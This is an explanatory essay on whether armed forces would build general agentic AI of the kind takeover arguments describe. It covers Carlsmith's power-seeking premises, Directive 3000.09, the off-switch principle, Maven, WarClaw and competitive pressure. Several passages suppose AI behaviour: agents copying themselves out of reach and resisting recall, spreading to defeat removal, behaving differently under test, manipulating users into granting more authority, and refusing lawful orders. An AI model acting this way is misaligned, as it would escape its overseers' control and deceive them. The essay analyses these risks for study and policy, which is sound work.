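# Would military AI programs build the general agentic systems behind takeover risk?

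## What would count as building a takeover-capable system

Military artificial intelligence covers every use of AI by armed forces, from software that schedules aircraft repairs to programs that pick out vehicles in drone footage. Researchers who study takeover risk ask whether AI systems could gain lasting power over humanity against its will. They mostly have in mind frontier models, the most capable general models of their time, which private laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic train. The two subjects overlap if a defence ministry builds or runs the kind of system that takeover arguments describe, rather than only narrow tools under close supervision.

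It matters whether armed forces would build takeover-capable systems because major AI laws exempt military use. The rules that lawmakers wrote for the most dangerous AI would not apply to those systems.

People who argue about whether military AI programs would build such systems often mean different things by those words. "Such systems" may mean anything from a drone that chooses its own target to a superhuman strategist, and "build" may mean anything from training a model to connecting a purchased one to a radar network.

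### What takeover arguments assume

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives the most useful account here. It divides the argument into six premises: (1) by 2070, people will be able to build a certain kind of AI system; (2) they will have strong incentives to do so; (3) versions that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than versions that do but still look attractive; (4) some deployed systems will seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage; (5) this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost its power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the probability of all six at about 5% in 2021 and above 10% a year later, and warned that the estimate was subjective and very unstable.

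Everything after the opening premise hangs on what kind of system it is, and Carlsmith gives it three properties.

Advanced capability means that the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. This is a lower bar than "superintelligence". The system need not match people at everything, and it may consist of many smaller programs working together, as long as the whole comes close to automating those tasks.

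A system does agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at the board game Go, meets this condition because it works out where a move is likely to lead before playing it. A thermostat does not, and neither does a program that writes an excellent business plan on request, unless it uses the plan to choose its own next actions.

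A system has strategic awareness if its model of the world is broad enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power. Carlsmith suggests that such a system could predict, about as well as a person can, what would happen if it had more computing power or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. It would also have to use these predictions when it plans. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game of Go, and Carlsmith thought that self-driving cars lacked it too.

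The properties matter in combination because of an argument called instrumental convergence. Money, computing capacity and freedom from interference help with almost any objective, so a capable planner with a faulty objective might conclude that it should get more of them and keep people from taking them away. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear meltdown, where the contamination is hard to clean up but does not resist the people cleaning it up. A power-seeking system would work against the people trying to correct it, so the damage could become permanent.

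The guidance program of a heat-seeking missile may steer better than any pilot could by hand, but steering one missile at one aircraft gives the program no hold over a society. The power stays with whoever owns the launchers. The program corrects its course as the target moves, much as a thermostat corrects a temperature, without comparing possible futures. It has no representation of its launcher, its government or its off switch. An image classifier does even less, since it only assigns labels such as "tank" or "lorry" to pictures. It may be more accurate than any analyst, and a commander who trusts it may kill the wrong people, but it has no goal in the world that more power would help it achieve.

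The distinction is less clear for more elaborate weapons. A cruise missile that plots its own route around radar stations does some planning, in roughly the sense that AlphaGo does, but its model of the world is still just a map with threats on it.

In a later essay, Carlsmith tightened the conditions. Planning has to drive the behaviour in question, the system has to stick to a plan long enough to finish it, and its objectives have to extend far enough into the future to leave time to gain power and then use it. He gives the example of a coding agent with ten minutes to complete a task. Breaking into extra computers might help in principle, but the agent wouldn't have time. An open-ended order to defend a network would leave plenty of time. Carlsmith also judged that existing agents already met many of these conditions, but he knew some readers would disagree and based his argument on where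 commercial development is heading.

### Four tests

Outsiders can rarely check Carlsmith's properties directly, especially in secret military systems. They can instead apply four simpler tests using evidence from doctrine, contracts and incident reports.

1. Breadth of tasks: can the same system do many unrelated kinds of work?
2. Planning over many steps: given a goal, can it break the goal down, carry out the steps and change course when one fails?
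3. Awareness of its own situation: does its behaviour reflect information about what it is, who oversees it and whether it is under test?
4. Authority to act without approval: what can it do before a person has agreed?

This test uses breadth as a rough proxy for advanced capability. A program that was superhuman at hacking and useless at everything else could satisfy Carlsmith's definition and still fail it. But a system confined to one domain has few ways to turn success there into power elsewhere. Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, a paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, also distinguish narrow agents, which pursue a single goal in a restricted environment, from general-purpose ones.

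A useful measure of a model's planning ability is how long a human would need for the tasks the model can complete alone. The research organisation METR uses this measure for programming work. Whether a company calls its product an agent is a poor guide. Rickli and Knappe describe "agent washing", in which companies rebrand ordinary chatbots as agents, and cite a 2025 estimate that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors claiming to sell agents actually did. Defence contractors have the same reasons to mislabel their products.

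The awareness test is narrower than Carlsmith's strategic awareness and easier to observe. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates his argument, treats situational awareness as a precondition for it. Situational awareness here means that some systems will have the information that they are AI systems, and whether they are in training or deployment. There is already some evidence of this. According to the press release in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, models can alter their behaviour to suit their context, which complicates safety testing. Good behaviour in a ministry's trials may therefore not carry over once the system is fielded.

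Authority is not one of Carlsmith's properties, and on his definition a system that can only answer questions may still count as a planner. His later essay covers authority under option control, which means limiting what a system is able to do, as opposed to motivation control, which shapes its objectives. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, distinguishes affordances, the resources and openings through which a system can affect the world, from permissions, the authorisations it has to use them. A model on a laptop with no network connection has few affordances, whatever its permissions. The paper also identifies a weakness in any test based on authority, since a very capable system might manipulate its users into granting it more. Formal authority on the day of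 delivery is therefore only a lower bound on the authority the system may come to have.

None of the four tests has a natural pass mark, so the results are best read as a profile. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) does this with four similar dimensions (autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality), giving AlphaGo and a driverless Waymo car different profiles instead of ranking them as more or less "agentic". A system that scores high on all four tests is not necessarily misaligned, that is, set on goals or methods that its developers and operators did not intend, but misalignment would be far more dangerous if it occurred in such a system.

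Military writing concentrates on authority and has its own terms for it. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can step in. The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) applies these terms to weapons and adds "out of the loop" for those that select and engage targets without further intervention once activated. A fire-and-forget missile counts as "in the loop" because a person picked the target, even though nobody steers the missile afterwards. The categories come from Directive 3000.09, the US rulebook for autonomy in weapons, and they depend on the operator's role and little on how sophisticated the technology is.

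The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the best-known American rule on military autonomy, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Readers often think it requires a human in the loop. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by CSIS before the 2023 revision, points out that the policy never used that phrase and did not ban autonomous weapons. The 2023 directive covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically but, according to the Congressional Research Service, not cyber capabilities. It therefore doesn't cover an agent that breaks into networks, even though such an agent may score high on all four tests.

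A person who nominally supervises a system may also have little control over it. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, asks whether control is meaningful when a person oversees a drone fleet but cannot intervene in time, or approves a target that a neural network proposed for reasons the person cannot follow.

A system's authority to act is, by itself, weak evidence that it could take over. Rickli and Knappe separate autonomy, the power to act independently, from agency, the degree to which a system adaptably achieves goals in complex environments with little supervision. A sea mine has plenty of autonomy because it can explode without anyone's approval, but it has no breadth, no plans and no representation of its own situation. A general model that drafts briefings for a staff officer is broad and perhaps capable of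 long plans, but it isn't allowed to do anything unasked. Takeover arguments apply only to a system that combines such capabilities with the authority to act on its own.

### What "build" can mean

A ministry can train a frontier model itself, which means buying the chips, gathering the data and hiring the researchers. It can also alter a model a laboratory has already trained, for instance by training it further on classified reports or making it less likely to refuse requests about weapons.

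A ministry can also leave the model unchanged and build an agent around it. Rickli and Knappe describe the usual parts: a perception module that takes in data, a cognitive module in which a large language model plans and decides, an action module that operates tools, and a learning module that feeds results back into later behaviour. Lastly, the ministry can connect an agent to important systems or resources, such as a weapon, a classified network, a budget or a channel for giving orders to people.

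Training, assembly and connection bear on different tests. Training largely determines a system's breadth and probably much of what it knows about its own situation, since Carlsmith observes that training on large amounts of internet text is a poor way to limit what a model learns about its strategic position. Assembly turns a model's planning ability into long chains of action, and connection determines what authority the system has. A ministry that never trains a model can therefore still supply what is missing from a system that someone else trained.

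A military can build such a system without buying any single component that looks alarming. Carlsmith imagines a company automating its chief executive with several programs. One predicts earnings, another proposes plans that score well on that prediction, another estimates whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and another divides the chosen plan into jobs for further systems. Anyone who inspected these programs one at a time would find narrow tools that don't plan strategically, but the combination is designed to do so. A military headquarters could replace earnings with enemy losses and change little else.

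The answer depends heavily on what "build" means, as the Maven Smart System shows. Maven is made by the American company Palantir and integrates Claude, Anthropic's general model. Rickli and Knappe relay reports that the US military used Maven to help select targets in the war against Iran. Claude proposed hundreds of targets, ranked by importance and with coordinates, and the military struck around a thousand in the first 24 hours.

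If "build" means training a frontier model, the Department of Defense (which the current administration calls the Department of War) built nothing general, because Anthropic trained Claude. If it means altering a model, the answer depends on whether anyone changed Claude's training for the job, which the reported use did not require. If it means assembling an agent from a bought model, Palantir did at least part of that work for the department by connecting Claude to military data, though a system that proposes a list of targets is closer to a tool than to an agent. If it means connecting a model to consequential decisions, the department clearly did something relevant to takeover arguments by putting a general model into the process for choosing bombing targets.

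Even there, Claude proposed targets and the military carried out the strikes, so Maven had no authority to fire. A thousand targets in a day averages about one every minute and a half. That pace is a reason to watch whether such systems move from advising to acting, though it does not show that approval was a formality, because many staffs work in parallel and officers may have vetted some targets long before. People can cite Maven both for the claim that armed forces do not build general AI and for the claim that they are already arming it.

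### Takeover, loss of control, accident and escalation

Discussions of military AI run four kinds of harm together, and a short invented case for each helps to keep them apart.

In an accident, a classifier might label a column of ambulances as troop carriers, and a battery commander who has come to trust the program might order the battery to fire on them. The deaths are permanent, but the harm stops growing once the battery stops using the program.

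Two rival air-defence networks, responding to each other within seconds, could escalate a stray patrol into strikes on airbases before either government has made a decision. Both networks may have done exactly what their operators configured them to do. By then, switching off the software would not be enough to end the conflict, because the two states would already be fighting.

Operators lose control of a system when they can no longer direct, correct or stop it. For example, an agent ordered to map an enemy's computer network might copy itself onto machines its operators cannot reach and keep working after they recall it. This would be a loss of control even if the agent's only objective were to finish the map.

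In a takeover, many such agents spread through the logistics, communications and finances of several countries and use what they control there to permanently defeat every attempt to remove them.

The ambulance case also differs from the runaway agent in competence. Carlsmith gives the example of a system meant to make money on the stock market. If it loses money because it misjudged a share price, its behaviour is unintended but not misaligned, since its objective was fine. Misaligned behaviour is both unintended and competent, which he compares to a heat-seeking missile pursuing the wrong target. The missile resembles a misaligned agent only in this respect, because it cannot plan to keep itself in the air.

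Loss of control comes in degrees. Stix and colleagues sorted twelve scenarios from the literature by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They call the mild cases deviation. Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control ends in human extinction. Takeover is somewhat broader than strict loss of control, because people could survive a takeover without ever regaining power.

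Official definitions of "loss of control" differ. Stix and colleagues found that the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term only for cases with no clear path to regaining control, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not require that. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the 2026 edition says such scenarios might arise if systems could evade oversight and execute long-term plans. Computer Weekly reported the edition's conclusion that, as of February 2026, systems were not yet capable of causing these scenarios and nobody had the evidence to tell when they would be.

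Defence ministries were using the phrase "loss of control" long before people applied it to AI. Stix and colleagues list several meanings from US military documents, including an adversary seizing control of an autonomous or nuclear weapon, mishaps in air combat, and lost or stolen information. So a warning about loss of control in a Pentagon manual may have nothing to do with AI.

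## The case that militaries will keep to narrow, supervised systems

Officers have practical reasons, unrelated to takeover risk, to avoid general agentic systems. People who expect restraint can accept that militaries will use a great deal of AI. They claim that militaries will buy narrow weapons that can fire without anyone approving each shot and general models that can only advise, but will have little use for a general agent with permission to act.

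### Why an officer would choose the narrow tool

Commanders answer for what their forces do. Under international criminal law, a commander who should have known that subordinates were about to commit war crimes, and did nothing to stop them, can go to prison for those crimes. The rule makes sense because commanders can give orders, check that people follow them and punish those who don't, but they can't punish a program. If a planning agent reinterprets an order and shells fall on a village, the officer who switched it on takes the blame for a decision that no person made. A June 2026 White House memorandum orders the US armed forces to adopt AI faster, but it still holds commanders at every level personally accountable for its ban on unauthorised surveillance, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

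Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, an essay from the US National Defense University, object to commercial agents on these grounds. They were responding to a software writer who had welcomed "emergent" behaviour, meaning agent behaviour that nobody programmed or expected. They argue that in a headquarters such behaviour can go beyond what the commander intended, and they call it "insubordination by algorithm". They don't think better record-keeping solves the problem. An investigator could use a log to trace an agent's recommendation back to its data and still not learn why the action was justified, which somebody has to explain after a wrongful strike.

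Testing also favours narrow systems. Engineers certify a weapon by testing it in the conditions it is likely to meet and estimating how often it fails. This works fairly well for a missile's seeker, because the inputs are radar returns or heat and the outputs are movements of the fins. A general agent takes in free text, pictures and the results of its own earlier actions. A thousand successful trials as a supply planner are weak evidence about how the same model would coordinate air defence, and each new version of the model has to be assessed again. Researchers at Cornell University, in a paper quoted in Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war*, point out that a "waypoint-following drone cannot misinterpret an instruction", while an agent can. A programme manager who needs a certificate by a fixed date therefore has good reason to narrow the task until tests can cover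 it.

The law of war also imposes requirements that are hard to put into software. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, and they may not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they anticipate. This second rule, proportionality, requires somebody to weigh harm against advantage in a particular place and time, with no common unit for the two. Bombing a bridge may be lawful when an armoured column is about to cross it and unlawful the next day, when refugees are crossing. Lawyers disagree about whether a machine could ever make that judgment, and no treaty explicitly prohibits machines from trying. But the case for restraint requires only that a ministry's lawyers will more readily approve a weapon if a person has fixed its targets and area in advance.

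Hardware also limits the software a drone can run. A single server of the kind that runs large language models can draw around ten kilowatts, which is more than a small drone uses to stay in the air, and an enemy can jam the radio link to any computer behind the lines. The software aboard the drone therefore has to be small. In practice it is often a program that keeps a camera locked on a vehicle for the last stretch of the flight. Jamming does push armies towards autonomy, but in narrow programs that do hardly any planning.

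This constraint is much looser at a headquarters, which has mains electricity and indoor space for equipment. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June memorandum lists an order to build high-security computing facilities that can run future AI systems at scale. A general model in such a facility could direct hundreds of simple drones whenever its communication links to them worked. So the hardware argument is good only for systems at the edge of the battlefield.

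The last reason is that states buy weapons to get their way, and a weapon that may disobey is of little use to them. If it interpreted orders in its own way, it might start a war the government wanted to avoid, or fail to fight one it had chosen. If an enemy could turn it against its owner with a clever message, it would be worse than useless. Neither armies nor AI safety researchers want a system that resists correction.

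Armies do not always stop using a weapon that harms their own side, though. When British troops released chlorine at Loos in 1915, the wind blew some of it back over their own trenches. Britain went on using gas for the rest of the war and found better ways to deliver it. An army with an unreliable agent might likewise keep it and try to fix it. The argument also works only if the army knows about the danger, and it cannot account for a fault that never appeared in trials.

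A more basic gap is that nearly all of these arguments are for systems that officers can control, and a narrow system is only one way to get that. If a laboratory offered a general agent that seemed to obey, much of the case for narrow systems would disappear, though the agent would still be hard to test.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy requires procedures based on much of this reasoning. The current version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced one from 2012. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Department 90 days to update the directive again.

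The definitions depend on who selects the target. A weapon system is autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself once activated. It is semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A drone is therefore semi-autonomous if an operator sends it after three tanks on a certain road, and autonomous if the operator sends it to destroy any tank of that model in the valley. An "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon has a person on the loop, who can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

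The directive does not define the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that all these weapons must allow for. The Arms Control Association noted that the 2023 revision again did not clarify the phrase, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguities of the 2012 text. Officials checking a design have to look for human judgment in both the planning and the operation of the weapon's use, so the judgment may come hours before the weapon fires.

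The surrounding requirements are more substantial. A weapon must finish its engagements within a time frame and area that fit the commander's intentions, or else break off or ask the operator for further instructions. Operators need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Carlsmith's conditions for takeover include objectives that extend far enough into the future for a system to gain power and use it. A weapon that must stop after twenty minutes inside a ten-kilometre box does not have enough time to do this.

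Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The first approval must come from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior American officer. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Both reviews cover the human role, the testing (first the plans, later the results) and a legal review, among other things. The first also checks that the design limits the time and area of engagements. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings come to differ substantially from what the officials approved.

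Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or deployed drones against sudden or massed attack, provided they fire at objects such as missiles and not at people. Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are exempt too. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

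A general agent would have trouble getting through this process if officials applied it strictly. Testers have to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", and after fielding they may have to test every new "operating state" separately and re-examine the whole weapon when the way it moves between states changes. These requirements suit a machine whose states an engineer can list, such as searching, tracking and firing. Nobody can write such a list for a language model that plans in free text and carries a memory from one job to the next. If the model were updated frequently, officials would also have to keep deciding whether its algorithms had changed enough for a new review.

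Still, Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the revision, told reporters that the process is a review and not a ban (Breaking Defense, 2023). Reviewers could approve a general agent if they judged it good enough. The directive also defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, and the Department decides what is acceptable.

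### The off-switch principle

Directive 3000.09 draws on the Department's five principles for AI, which apply to uses well beyond weapons. The most relevant principle here is that AI should be "governable". In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, an outside advisory panel, proposed in its *DIB AI Principles supporting document* that people or an automatic mechanism should be able to disengage or deactivate a fielded system that showed "unintended escalatory or other behavior". According to Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense*, the board included automatic shut-off because it accepted that people could not be in the loop all the time.

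The Department of Defense adopted the principles in February 2020 but shortened this one, dropping the words about escalation and automatic shut-off. Under the adopted version, the department's engineers must build AI that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people can disengage or deactivate if it shows unintended behaviour. PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* quotes Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, as saying "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" such systems.

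Governability is the right property to ask for, since a power-seeking system would try to stop people from switching it off. But the principle gives engineers a goal without a test of whether they have met it. Pressing the off switch during a trial would show whether people can shut down an image classifier, but it would show much less about an agent that could tell when it was being tested.

A second principle, that AI be "reliable", favours narrow systems more directly. It requires AI to have explicit, well-defined uses, and the Department to test it within those uses over its whole life. Taken literally, that would rule out giving a headquarters a general agent and letting the staff work out how to use it. The Department could get round this by listing many well-defined uses for one general model.

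In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reported on how far the Department follows its own principles. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* records 378 AI uses across the Department as of February and looks at a selection that includes automatic target recognition and agentic AI. The auditors surveyed officials from ten projects about the Department's "responsible AI" tenets, set out in a 2021 memo. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most projects had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. Four officials answered that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after fielding it.

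Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The state of the office in charge is harder to excuse. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts, that 29 of the 64 steps in the Department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April 2026, and that the council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR in an article republished by KJZZ that the tenets were a memo and not a formal instruction. With so few people assigned to enforce them, the tenets are a weak reason to expect restraint.

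### Autonomy that armed forces turned down

Armed forces have sometimes used less autonomy than they had available. In the 1980s the US Navy carried a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that could fly beyond the horizon to the area where a Soviet warship had last been, search for it and attack with no further human input. The target could sail a long way during a half-hour flight, and a merchant ship might be in its place when the missile arrived. The Navy withdrew the missile in the 1990s without ever firing it in combat, partly because of doubts about hitting the wrong ship and partly because the Soviet fleet was no longer the threat the missile was built for.

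Former Soviet officers have said that in the early 1980s planners considered a system that would launch a nuclear strike with no human decision if an attack had killed the country's leaders. They said the planners instead chose Perimeter, in which duty officers in a protected bunker would make the final decision. These officers would have been following procedures set by others, perhaps with no way of reaching anyone above them, but the Soviet military evidently preferred this to leaving the decision to a machine.

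The third case is a commercial product, the Super aEgis II, a sentry gun designed by the South Korean company DoDAAM that could find people and fire at them automatically. One of the company's engineers told the BBC in 2015 that all its customers had asked for safeguards because they were afraid the gun would make a mistake. DoDAAM added a password and a manual firing command. No treaty or activist forced the change, so this is the best of the three cases for the view that armies themselves want supervised weapons.

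All three cases concern permission to fire, the fourth test in the previous section. None involves breadth or long planning, since nobody had a general agent to offer. Keeping a person involved also caused little delay in each case. Where seconds count, navies have for decades let close-in guns fire automatically at incoming missiles, and the directive's exemption for local defence covers weapons like these. Past restraint is therefore decent evidence that armed forces keep people in place when they have time to, but not much evidence about what they will do when a person slows them down.

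### Small models trained for military work

Some suppliers now offer armed forces small models built for military tasks. The clearest example is WarClaw, an agent released in 2026 by EdgeRunner AI, a veteran-founded American company. EdgeRunner trains its models in large cloud data centres on selected military material, with help from former operators, but the finished models can run on a unit's own computers without an internet connection. WarClaw searches databases, interprets intelligence reports, drafts briefings and automates routine work in programs such as Word and Outlook.

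The founder, Tyler Xuan Saltsman, told Defense One that the agents can't choose a strategy for completing a task without their operator's permission, and that people can audit how the agents work. The company has contracts or research agreements with US Special Operations Command and the school that trains special forces, and it is working with the Navy to put its software on submarines and warships. Defense One describes a wider trend away from the big frontier models towards smaller, customised ones.

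WarClaw fits several of the reasons for restraint. Its maker says it runs on modest hardware, works when the link is down, and asks before acting, but none of these claims comes from an independent test. The sales pitch also draws on a paper Saltsman co-wrote, which reports that agents built on well-known language models rejected military commands about 98% of the time. He has an obvious interest in that result, so the figure needs care.

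Refusing an order is also a different kind of disobedience from going further than the order, which is the kind behind takeover risk. Training on military material may stop a model from refusing orders without making it less likely to exceed them, and a model that has learned never to refuse has lost one way it might have stopped a bad order.

A small model is not necessarily narrow. WarClaw does several unrelated kinds of office and intelligence work and strings steps together to finish a job, so it scores higher on breadth and planning than any guided missile. Its size and its need for permission limit it, but the user could relax the permission requirement without buying anything new. WarClaw is better evidence that some units want control over their AI than that they want single-purpose AI. Other parts of the government want the opposite kind of product, since the June 2026 memorandum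 also orders agencies to quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors.

### Where the case is weakest

Much of the literature on human control is about what armed forces ought to do. Annett and Giordano conclude that agents as the main drivers of decisions are "fundamentally inappropriate" for military command, and recommend teams in which people keep the authority. Many officers may agree, but the essay is advice to a department that was already looking to buy agents.

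In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, the philosopher Davidovic (2026) imagines a commander who says in ordinary language that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage and asks which one. Older software could pursue only the goals its programmers had anticipated, but an agent built on a language model could take up this new goal at once, send more sensors to look, and weigh conflicting reports against each other. Davidovic argues that this ability is the reason such agents shouldn't do this work in lethal operations, because the agent does the interpreting that a human used to do. She considers a ban but rejects it as unrealistic, because the features that worry her are the ones that make the agents worth buying.

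Her example falls outside Directive 3000.09 too. The directive covers weapon systems and excludes unarmed vehicles, any autonomous system that isn't a weapon, and cyber capabilities, which the 2012 version had already excluded. An agent that plans a campaign, sorts intelligence or manages a fleet of reconnaissance drones needs no senior review under it. Software that only suggests targets apparently needs none either, because a semi-autonomous weapon is allowed to find and rank potential targets as long as an operator chooses among them. A general model could therefore do most of a staff's analysis of whom to attack without any weapon counting as autonomous. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic's *New US policy on autonomous weapons flawed* adds that the directive binds only the Department of Defense, so it doesn't apply to the CIA, which has flown armed drones for years.

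Some supervision exists outside weapons. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since September 2026, that requires a person to review and approve any change AI makes to software critical for security or safety. More rules of this kind could follow, but the current ones are scattered and govern particular tasks such as writing code. None is comparable to the two-stage review that an autonomous weapon must pass.

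Testing requirements are also easier to change than they look. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Department to finish legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the same memo bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Counter-drone weapons are about as narrow as military AI gets, so the memo is not a step towards general agents, but it shows that a defence secretary who thinks testing takes too long can shorten it.

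Another argument on this side applies even if armed forces give AI control of many guns, because being able to fire a gun does not make a system able to take over. To hold power over humanity permanently, AI systems would have to keep themselves supplied with electricity, chips and spare parts, and defeat people trying to cut off those supplies. A program that aims a turret is no closer to running a chip factory than one that sorts parcels. A system that could sustain and defend itself in this way would not need an army to arm it, since it could buy, steal or build weapons, or persuade people to use them on its behalf. By this reasoning, a swarm of armed drones may kill a great many people without adding much to the risk of takeover, and an unarmed civilian agent may add more.

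The reasoning seems right for narrow weapons. It is less reassuring for a general system whose owner has given it weapons, because people might notice something wrong while a system is acquiring them, and a system that already controls a warship can skip that stage. The systems that could use this head start are the planners and cyber agents, which the weapons rules don't cover.

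## The case that competition pushes militaries toward general, fast-acting agents

An officer may prefer a narrow, supervised tool, but the enemy may choose differently. People who expect competition to prevail can accept that commanders dislike unpredictable software and that nobody has a good way to test a general agent. They claim that a state whose officers approve every step will begin to lose to one whose officers don't, and will then stop requiring approval, perhaps before any fighting starts if its generals expect to lose.

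### How an enemy changes the choice

The argument starts with the advantage of acting quickly. Suppose a lorry carrying rockets stops, fires and drives away within five minutes. An army that takes ten minutes to confirm the sighting, pick a gun and approve the shot will always be too late, while one that takes two minutes has a chance each time the lorry stops. The faster army has the advantage even if its judgment is somewhat worse, because the slower army decides after the lorry has gone.

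Navies let guns fire automatically at incoming missiles because people react too slowly. A missile that crosses the horizon 30 kilometres away at 300 metres a second reaches the ship in 100 seconds, and several may come at once. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, expects this small area of machine control to grow. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, recorded in October 2025, he said that several decades from now, swarms of thousands of drones on both sides of a front line might react to each other while AI systems find new targets. Commanders would be like coaches on the sidelines, able to change the general instructions but not to step in during play.

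Scharre uses the term "battlefield singularity" for the tipping point at which combat becomes too fast for people to respond. He considers it dangerous because nobody knows how to limit or end a war that moves faster than its commanders can follow. Senior American officers usually say they want people in the loop, and Scharre compares their reluctance to give up that control to the reluctance of cavalry officers faced with tanks. But he told Rodriguez that "the ultimate arbiter is what works on the battlefield", so he thinks officers' preferences only delay the change.

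An enemy can also push a military toward autonomy by jamming the link between a drone and its operator. Many drones in Ukraine now have AI that takes over for the last 500 metres, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). A military that sends a machine beyond reliable radio contact has to decide in advance what the machine may do alone, or it will do nothing when the link fails.

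Staff work grows too. Armies divide into squads, platoons and companies because nobody can give orders to ten thousand soldiers one by one. Scharre imagines a football match with a hundred players a side and fifty balls, which human teams could play only by organising themselves completely differently. He thinks networked robots could coordinate perfectly. But they would also create work for a headquarters, because each drone needs batteries, spare parts and a share of crowded airspace, and sends back pictures that somebody must interpret. Adding officers helps only up to a point, because they have to brief one another.

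The need for speed and the threat of jamming would by themselves favour fast, narrow programs like those in missile defence. Staff work favours more general systems because it combines many kinds of task. Planning an attack for the next morning means judging the enemy's intentions, checking whether bridges can carry tanks, finding fuel, asking lawyers about targets and writing orders that tired people will understand. Narrow programs could do parts of this, but somebody would still have to carry results from one to the next, whereas a general agent could do that too. Competition therefore pushes hardest towards general agents in headquarters, and much less in weapons.

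The last step in the argument is that a government may delegate because it fears its rival will do so first. Scharre quotes Bob Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" and "their decisions are bad, but they're faster". Scharre adds that governments can count each other's tanks and aircraft but can't easily tell whose swarming software is better without fighting. It would be just as hard to check a rival's promise to keep people in the loop, since the rival might need only a software update to break it.

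### Agents in headquarters

In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, Jensen and Strohmeyer argue for putting AI agents into command staffs. They think the American staff structure, which dates from Napoleon's time, is too slow, and that large central staffs are vulnerable to China's plans to disrupt American decision-making with cyberattacks, jamming and long-range strikes. They want smaller staffs in which AI combines intelligence, refines threat assessments and recommends actions, which they say shortens decisions from days to minutes. Of the three designs they examined (Networked, Relational and Adaptive), they judged Adaptive the most effective and resilient.

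Jensen and Strohmeyer make a case for agents with broad abilities and long plans but little formal authority. They want human experts to manage the systems, verify recommendations and take over if the networks fail. These checks are hard to combine with the promised speed. If agents prepare in ten minutes a plan that used to take a staff three days, an officer who spends a day verifying it loses most of the speedup, while one who spends five minutes can verify very little. If an enemy skips the checks, the officer will be more tempted to spend only five minutes.

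Strohmeyer is director of agentic warfare and strategy at Scale AI, which sells AI to the Pentagon, and the Pentagon's AI office supported the report. If the armed forces followed the report's advice, the company would profit and the office would gain work and money. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they are reasons to want independent trials before believing a figure such as "days to minutes".

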